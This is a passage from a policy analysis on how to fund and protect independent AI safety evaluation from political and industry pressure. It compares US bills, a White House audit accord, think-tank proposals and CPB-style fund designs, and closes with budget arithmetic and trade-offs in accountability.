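*The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* mainly criticises the office's lack of resources. The bill creates the position of Under Secretary in a single line of its definitions and gives it no budget or special hiring powers, yet requires three sets of regulations within 180 days. The bill's fees would cover only the cost of registering developers. The article acknowledges that the sponsors could still fix this.

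Sexton objects instead that nobody would have to decide whether a model is safe before its release. He wants mandatory vetting by CAISI or licensed verifiers. He acknowledges that an agency might take years to decide on models that appear every few months, and that a White House could abuse the power to block releases. Verifiers would put some distance between the White House and the tests, but they would have more trouble getting classified information.

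The FRONTIER Act partly addresses the danger of abuse. Its emergency orders would be the only way for a federal official to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would lapse after 45 days and a final one after 90 unless the Secretary made a new finding. The developer could demand a hearing and then go to court. This would be a considerable improvement on the unexplained directive against Anthropic's Fable 5, although an administration could still try to use other grounds, such as export control.

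The bill would also stop states from imposing new audit and verification duties on developers. A single national standard would spare companies from satisfying several sets of rules, but it would also make the federal licensing office more valuable to capture, because states could not offer an alternative. California, for example, has passed SB 813 to certify its own verifiers by 2028.

LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The American Institute of Physics' bill tracker entry, *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), records no step after the committee vote in June. Any bill that has not become law when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to start again.

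### Anthropic's bill and the White House accord

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), evaluators would need no licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called this weaker than the main bill before Congress. Anthropic's bill would also override some state laws. Anthropic said the wording of that provision was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it.

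Anthropic has an interest in making it hard for the government to block models. But both provisions would also limit political capture, because officials could not exclude an evaluator by refusing it a licence and would have to prove their case to a judge before taking a model off the market. The drawbacks are that a weak or friendly evaluator could also work without a licence, and a court might act too slowly in an emergency.

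The White House has chosen a voluntary arrangement. Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX signed an accord with it in September and have now agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). They also aim to have independent committees of their boards review compliance by the end of January. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

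Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a "giant loophole" in the accord and asks who will audit the auditors. Her firm sells accredited AI assurance, so she would benefit from stricter rules about who may do this work, but the question is a good one. The accord leaves each company to hire its own auditor and, unlike the rules for Gujarat's factories, imposes no legal duty to submit audits.

### A clearinghouse to assign the auditors

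The Federation of American Scientists, a science-policy think tank, proposes a federal clearinghouse in *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026). The clearinghouse would accredit private auditors and assign them to audits, so developers would not choose their own auditors. Developers who opted in would pay fees to finance the system.

According to the memo, the proposal is partly a response to two Supreme Court decisions, including *Trump v. Slaughter*, that are likely to erode neutral technical oversight by independent agencies. Private auditors would do the technical work, and the government would oversee them.

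This plan follows the Gujarat evidence more closely than any of the bills do, because a developer would not pick its own auditor. However, having private firms do the testing would not by itself protect the clearinghouse from political capture. It would be a federal body, so the President or a department head would probably appoint its leaders, who could then assign a lenient auditor to a favoured company. The clearinghouse could largely prevent this by drawing auditors in a public lottery from those qualified for the job.

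The opt-in fee is a harder problem. Suppose five developers each pay $20 million a year. If one leaves because it dislikes its auditor, the clearinghouse loses a fifth of its income, so its managers have a reason to keep every developer content. A compulsory fee would remove this pressure, but Congress would have to impose it on a powerful industry. An opt-in fee is easier to introduce, and buyers or insurers might eventually make it costly for a developer to stay out.

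### Plans that mainly pay for work

Some proposals need much less legal power because they would only spend money. The Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, proposed a federally funded research and development centre in an earlier memo, *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda*. Such a centre is a laboratory that an outside organisation runs for a government department under a long-term contract, as the California Institute of Technology runs the Jet Propulsion Laboratory for NASA. The Commerce Department would choose the operator and Congress would fund the centre.

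The laboratory would build benchmarks, evaluate new models and develop ways to measure what AI models can do. A small version with dozens of staff might cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. The memo's comparison for the full version is the Software Engineering Institute, which has about 700 staff and a budget of about $130 million.

The main argument for using a contractor is that it could pay more than the civil service. New PhDs who join AI companies often receive twice the maximum that most government employees can earn, and senior researchers at least five times as much. A contractor could also offer researchers freedom to publish.

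According to the memo, closer supervision by the Energy Department led to complaints of micromanagement at similar laboratories, and some have drifted beyond their original purpose. Even in a good relationship, the department sets the objectives and the laboratory decides how to meet them. A Commerce Secretary could therefore direct the proposed laboratory away from testing American models without changing any results. The laboratory would also support American AI exports, so it would awkwardly combine testing with promotion, as the existing office does.

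*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025), published by Tech Policy Press, proposes that leading AI companies instead pay 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund. An independent nonprofit would run the fund and choose and pay the assessors, who would have to rotate between companies. The plan is modelled on the German inspection association that businessmen founded after a brewery boiler exploded in 1865. That association grew into today's TÜV product-testing organisations.

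Koivula and Tlaie estimate that this would raise $10 million to $50 million from each leading company, so six companies would provide $60 million to $300 million a year. The amount would grow automatically as companies spent more. But a developer that rents its computing power might report little capital spending and pay far too little, unless the formula also counted rent.

The fund would involve no politicians, which would protect it from political capture, but it would depend on the companies' continued goodwill. To address this, the plan includes penalties for companies that retaliate and a protected channel for assessors to report interference. A voluntary fund could hardly enforce such penalties against a company willing to leave. Koivula and Tlaie also rely on liability laws and cheaper insurance to give companies a reason to stay, but a legislature would have to pass the liability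 laws.

The federation's laboratory memo briefly describes the nonprofit for NIST as a separate proposal. Congress would authorise a NIST Foundation to raise private and philanthropic money for the agency, organise partnerships and run fellowships, much as the CDC Foundation supports the government's public health agency. CPB did the opposite, sending public money to private organisations. The federation doubts that the foundation could sustain work on the scale needed.

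The National AI Research Resource is the closest plan to a shared-tools fund in what it would buy. It began as a pilot in 2024 and gives researchers and students computing power, data and software. The House science committee voted 29 to 0 to put it into law on the same day it approved the testing-office bill. Obernolte argued that advanced research should not happen only behind the closed doors of large companies. The resource is for AI research in general, and the vote did not appropriate any money. Still, the vote suggests that both parties can support paying for shared equipment even while they disagree about state laws and regulation.

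### The missing combination

The table compares the main plans.

| Plan | Legal form | Source of money | Who chooses its leaders | What it pays for or decides | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security and Innovation Act | Office inside NIST | Appropriation, up to $20m a year | Commerce Secretary | Voluntary testing and standards | Approved by House committee in June |
| Draft Great American AI Act | Commerce Department office, plus private verifiers | Appropriation, $100m a year; developers pay verifiers | Commerce Secretary | Testing; licences for verifiers | Discussion draft, partly replaced by the FRONTIER Act |
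| FRONTIER Act | Commerce official, plus private verifiers | Developers pay verifiers; no budget for the official's office | Commerce Secretary | Licences; emergency orders on models | Pending in House committee |
| Evaluation clearinghouse | Federal body | Opt-in industry fees | Probably the President or a department head | Accreditation and assignment of auditors | Think-tank proposal |
| National AI laboratory | Contractor-run research centre | Appropriation | The operator, which the Commerce Department selects | Research, benchmarks and testing | Think-tank proposal |
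| AI Assessment Fund | Independent nonprofit | Voluntary share of companies' capital spending | The nonprofit | Selection and payment of assessors | Published proposal |

In every plan that Congress would fund, the Commerce Secretary would choose the leaders or the department would choose the contractor. The one plan with leaders outside the government relies on voluntary payments from the companies being assessed. No plan combines public money with a board that the administration does not control, which a CPB-style fund would need to improve on CPB. This omission is understandable because most of the plans respond to weak testing or conflicts of interest in the industry, and a bill's sponsors need the support of an administration that prefers to keep AI policy close to the White House.

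## How a CPB-style fund for AI evaluation would stand up to the same pressures

A fund for AI evaluation would share CPB's basic problem, because it would pay other organisations for work that might embarrass the politicians who supply its money. But evaluation differs from broadcasting in several ways, some of which would make the fund less vulnerable to political pressure and others more so.

### How evaluation differs from broadcasting

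By 2025 the two parties' voters disagreed sharply about public broadcasting. In a survey that March, 44% of Republicans and Republican leaners wanted to end federal funding for NPR and PBS, and 19% wanted to keep it, according to Radio Ink's *Poll*. Among Democrats and Democratic leaners, 5% wanted to end it and 69% to keep it. They disagree much less about AI safety. 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans think AI is developing too fast (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*).

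Test results are also less obviously partisan than news programmes, since a model's ability to break into a network doesn't favour either party. The people who run the tests are easier to attack than the results. Curi reports that some White House officials and AI executives think existing evaluators are too close to the leading companies. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. METR says he joined after the investigation ended. The field is so small that connections like this are hard to avoid, and a fund that mostly paid people from it would face the same accusation.

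The fund would have far fewer local supporters than CPB, which paid stations in every state. It could spread its grants to win more, but $100 million divided equally among the 435 House districts would give each about $230,000, perhaps enough for one well-paid researcher. It would probably do better to fund good evaluators wherever they are and accept weaker political support. Large contractors such as Booz Allen also evaluate AI systems for clients, according to Curi. They have more experience defending a budget in Congress than small nonprofits, but they also have other government business to protect.

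Secrecy would be a bigger problem for this fund than it was for CPB. Anyone can watch a documentary and decide whether it is biased, but few people can judge a test of a model's hacking ability, and officials may have a good security reason to withhold the result. Officials can also restrict access to the model. In June 2026 OpenAI agreed to offer GPT-5.6 Sol only to customers the Trump administration had approved (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). An administration with that influence could refuse to approve a critical evaluator.

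Broadcasters don't usually need permission from the people they report on, but evaluators depend on the companies they examine. That dependence probably grows as their work improves. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it wants to be an embedded evaluator, but the reasoning is sound.

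Apollo's own experience since then shows how fragile such access can be. Its head of research, Alex Meinke, complained that OpenAI had reduced the scope of Apollo's assessment to "one part of one model's training" (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*). OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that researchers at Nightingale, an AI safety group, fear the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definite finding.

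Delay also does more damage to evaluation than to broadcasting, because a broadcaster can usually show a programme later. OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June 2026 and launched GPT-6 Sol 88 days later, on 22 September. If a President withheld an evaluator's money for the 45 days that the Impoundment Control Act allows, the evaluator could lose about half the time between two models.

Finally, the companies under evaluation are very rich and have a large stake in the findings. Technology shares fell sharply after the November 2026 elections, partly because investors feared the new Congress would slow AI development, according to Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026), a Reuters report. A bad test result could hurt one company's share price, giving it a strong reason to lobby against the fund. Its competitors might defend the fund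 out of the same financial interest, at least until their own models failed a test.

### Would Congress support such a fund?

*Democratic midterm wins set stage for tougher tech and AI scrutiny* (Bracy, 2026) reports that Democrats won both the House and the Senate in November 2026. From January 2027, President Trump will therefore need Democratic votes for a rescission like the one that ended CPB's funding. A new fund would probably be safe from a rescission for two years, although Trump could still withhold money the Treasury had not yet paid out.

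Creating the fund would be harder. Claims Journal reports that Democrats plan to introduce bills requiring independent tests of advanced AI, but that Trump has repeatedly rejected mandatory rules. If he vetoed a bill and every member voted, an override would take 290 representatives and 67 senators. Sponsors could instead attach the fund to one of the routine bills that Congress must pass each year. That route suits a $100 million grant programme better than a licensing system, because Congress already debates spending in such bills and a fund would impose no duties on companies. But the fund would compete for attention with healthcare, which House Democratic leaders are emphasising early, according to ABC News' *House Democrats will start their majority focused on boosting healthcare* (2026).

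Trump might sign a bill creating the fund only if he could appoint its directors, so supporters might prefer to wait for a friendlier President. A fund that Democrats created alone in 2029 might have a better board. But unlike a fund created by a Democratic Congress and a Republican President, it could later face the complete change of party control that Carpenter and Lewis found most dangerous.

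Polls suggest the public would approve of the general idea. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 86% of Americans would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development, and 9% would not. *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a poll by the progressive group Navigator Research, found that 61% of Republicans and 74% of Democrats wanted more regulation. When its respondents picked up to three bodies they most trusted to regulate AI, independent experts outside government and industry came first with 48%, ahead of a new federal agency with 33%. This is encouraging for an arm's-length body, but neither poll measured whether people would pay for one.

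The support is also shallow. Only 21% of Navigator Research's respondents put AI among the five issues that the President and Congress should focus on, compared with 61% for the cost of living. AI's share had tripled since December 2025.

Polling on CPB suggests that relying on such majorities is risky. In July 2025, just before the Senate voted to cancel CPB's money, a Harris poll for NPR found that 58% of Republicans supported federal funding for public radio, according to WRVO's *National poll shows widespread American support for federally funded public radio* (2025). Four months earlier, Pew had found that only 19% of Republicans wanted to keep funding NPR and PBS. The questions differed, and a third of all Pew respondents were unsure. Many of the Republicans who agreed with Harris's statement probably had no firm opinion, so they were unlikely to punish a member of Congress for voting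 against the funding. Support for AI evaluation looks broad enough to help create a fund, but it might not protect the fund from a popular President who told his party to end it.

### Four designs and six pressures

Suppose that a fund spends $100 million a year on test software, benchmarks, computing and grants to independent evaluators. It has no power to compel companies to do anything. It could take one of four forms:

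- **Government office.** A department runs the fund, its secretary appoints the head, and Congress votes the money each year.
- **CPB copy.** The President appoints all the directors of a private corporation with the Senate's consent, and Congress votes its money two years ahead. Its articles contain from the start the limit on dismissals that CPB's board adopted in 2025.
- **Fee corporation.** Scientific academies and universities choose the directors of a private corporation. A law fixes a fee on large AI developers, and the Treasury must pass the proceeds on at once.
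- **Endowed nonprofit.** The directors of a nonprofit registered under state law choose their own successors, and live off capital that Congress or private donors have already paid in.

The table rates how well each form would resist six pressures that officials or companies have already used. The ratings assume the conditions of 2025, with a determined President and narrow majorities for his party in both houses of Congress. "Weak" means the pressure would probably succeed within months, "partial" means it might fail or succeed only in part, and "strong" means it would probably fail.

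| Pressure | Government office | CPB copy | Fee corporation | Endowed nonprofit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dismissing directors | Weak | Partial | Strong | Strong |
| Steering a grant | Weak | Weak | Partial | Strong |
| Halting publication | Weak | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Barring a named grantee | Weak | Partial | Strong | Strong |
| Cancelling future money | Weak | Weak | Partial | Strong |
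| Withdrawing model access | Partial | Weak | Weak | Weak |

These ratings are judgements, and several rest on a single case.

**Dismissing directors.** The head of a government office has almost no protection, as Collin Burns found. CPB's directors resisted dismissal for months, and a similar corporation that had CPB's removal rule from the start should protect its directors at least as well. But no court has upheld such a rule in a final decision, and a President could wait for directors' terms to expire. The President would have no obvious power to dismiss the directors of the other two bodies, because he would not have appointed them and they would not exercise government authority.

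**Steering a grant.** A minister can tell a government office which projects to support. CPB's board gave way over the NPR satellite contract even though CPB is private, and a copy with the same source of money would have the same reason to give way. Funding the corporation through a fee would remove the yearly threat to its budget, but this version still gets only a partial rating because the academies and universities that chose its directors would themselves depend on federal research money, so a President could put pressure on them. An endowed nonprofit would be least exposed to political pressure, though its donors might try to steer it.

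**Halting publication.** A government office has to obey an instruction to stop publishing, like the one the US testing office received in June 2026. The three private bodies could refuse, and their grants could let evaluators publish without asking the fund. That grant term would help most with a CPB copy, whose directors might prefer that results go unpublished. None of the three gets a strong rating because the government could still restrict results that relied on classified information, and a company could impose similar limits in exchange for access.

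**Barring a named grantee.** Government departments acted on Trump's order against NPR and PBS within a day, and a small evaluator might not survive as long as the broadcasters did while waiting for a court ruling. CPB refused to obey the order, and a fund modelled on it might do the same, but directors whom the President had chosen for their loyalty could quietly reject the evaluator's applications. The President would have no such allies on the boards of the fee corporation and the nonprofit unless the people who chose those directors wanted them there.

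Congress can stop funding a government office by leaving it out of the next budget, and the President can withhold money Congress has already approved. To cancel a CPB-style corporation's future funding, opponents would have to win a vote in each house, as CPB's opponents did in 2025. Opponents of the fee-funded corporation would have to repeal its fee, but they might be able to use the budget procedure that needs only 51 Senate votes, so the fee gives only partial protection. Congress cannot rescind money that a nonprofit already holds, but it could tax the endowment's income.

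**Withdrawing model access.** This is the only pressure that a government office resists best. Developers have many reasons to stay on good terms with the government, and officials can steer access towards their own testers. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026), citing Politico, reports that in September 2026 the White House asked the two companies to keep new models from UK AISI until American officials had reviewed them. A senior official said this was US policy for every new frontier model. UK AISI has since published results on GPT-6 Astra, so it did not lose access altogether.

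A company could therefore deny access to an independent fund's evaluators, either by its own choice or because the White House asked it to. An American nonprofit would not raise the same concern about foreign testers, but it would have no more legal right to access a model than UK AISI has. The White House accord does not create that right, since Trump called it only morally binding, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

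A fund could at least insist on fair terms for the work it pays for. Mowshowitz quotes one that OpenAI has already accepted. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from a report, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable.

The number of "strong" ratings is therefore a poor way to choose between the designs. An endowed nonprofit has four, but if developers refused to cooperate, it could pay only for shared tools and tests of public products and models anyone can download. That work would be useful but would miss most of what happens before release.

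### Paying for $100 million a year

A $100 million budget would be ten times the US testing office's yearly appropriation, slightly more than UK AISI's, and less than a fifth of CPB's last appropriation.

If Congress voted the money two years ahead, as it did for CPB, it could rescind up to $200 million at any time. Suppose the fund received this year's $100 million on 1 October, the first day of the fiscal year. Next year's $100 million would already be in law, and in the spring Congress would vote another $100 million for the year after that. From then until October, the Treasury would hold $200 million that a simple majority could cancel. The October payment would reduce that to $100 million until the next spring vote. Voting the money three years ahead would raise the maximum to $300 million without making any of it harder to cancel. Congress would protect the fund better by paying it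 earlier.

An endowment is the extreme form of that approach. If a fund spends a share *r* of its capital each year and needs an annual budget *B*, it needs capital of *B*/*r*. A budget of $100 million therefore requires about $3.3 billion at a 3% spending rate, $2.5 billion at 4%, and $2 billion at 5%. Spending 4% a year keeps the fund's purchasing power steady if its investments earn about 4% a year more than inflation after costs, which is plausible over decades but far from guaranteed.

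That calculation also assumes that the cost of evaluation rises only with inflation. If investments earned 6% a year before inflation but the cost of the work grew by 10% a year, a $2.5 billion endowment would run out in its 19th year. The cost could also fall as computing gets cheaper, but more capable models seem likely to need longer and more complex tests.

To provide $2.5 billion, Congress would have to pay 25 years of grants at once. Judging by CPB's record, a similar body would have roughly a 29% chance of losing its funding within 20 years, though the margin of error is very wide. A legislature might reasonably refuse to pay so much in advance to avoid that risk, especially for a fund with no track record. Few private donors could pay that much, and many of those who could made their money from AI or have invested in it.

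A temporary endowment would be cheaper. A fund that spent $100 million a year for ten years and then closed would need about $810 million if its investments earned 4% above inflation. Congress could renew it if the work was still useful.

A fee would require no capital. A $100 million fee divided equally among the six companies that signed the White House accord would be about $17 million each. They could easily afford this, so they would probably object more to the principle than to the amount. But Nvidia mainly sells chips, and the other five differ greatly in size, so a fair law would charge them according to a measure such as spending on computing power. The corporation would also need a reserve, perhaps a year's budget, in case a company disputed its bill or Congress let the fee expire.

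### What the public gives up

If politicians cannot control the fund, voters cannot correct it through their representatives. This is a serious drawback because the fund's directors could favour their friends, keep paying for outdated tests or exaggerate dangers to attract attention, and some of these faults would be hard for outsiders to see.

A government office keeps the most accountability. If it wastes money or ignores an important risk, voters can blame the President, Congress can question its head, and a new administration can replace that person quickly. Chief Justice Roberts made this argument for presidential control in *Trump v. Slaughter*. The argument is less convincing when officials conceal their instructions to the office, because voters cannot blame them for instructions they don't know about.

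A fund modelled on the CPB would keep some public control through presidential appointments, Senate confirmation and regular congressional votes on its funding. But its private status could leave a chairman as free as Kenneth Tomlinson was when he commissioned his study of programme guests. It would also be harder to hold anyone responsible for the fund's failures, because the President, Congress and the directors could blame one another.

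The fee corporation would give up more. Nobody elected the academies and universities that would choose its directors, and they might prefer academic research to the practical tests the public needs. Some of the universities would also want grants from the fund. Congress would no longer compare the fund's budget with other uses of public money each year, and developers would have to pay even if they thought the fund's work was poor. An expiry date like PCORI's would force Congress to review the fund, but might make the directors timid as the date approached.

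The endowed nonprofit would be the hardest to correct, because a board that chooses its own successors can hold the same opinions for decades. If most of the first directors came from the small group of people who already work on AI safety, critics would accuse the fund of serving one movement with public money, and voters could do nothing about it. An evaluator with unpopular views might also be worse off than under a government body, because the First Amendment would not stop a private nonprofit from rejecting it for those views.

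Some kinds of accountability don't require political control. A fund could publish its reasons for every grant, let applicants appeal to an outside panel, and pay a second team to repeat a random sample of its evaluations. The Government Accountability Office could audit its spending. CPB's inspector general exposed Tomlinson's conduct without any power over programmes. These methods depend on directors who care about their reputation, or on somebody who can act when they don't. The founders of a nonprofit could let a court remove a director for proven misconduct, but poor judgement is harder to prove, and no court would remove a director for choosing the wrong tests.
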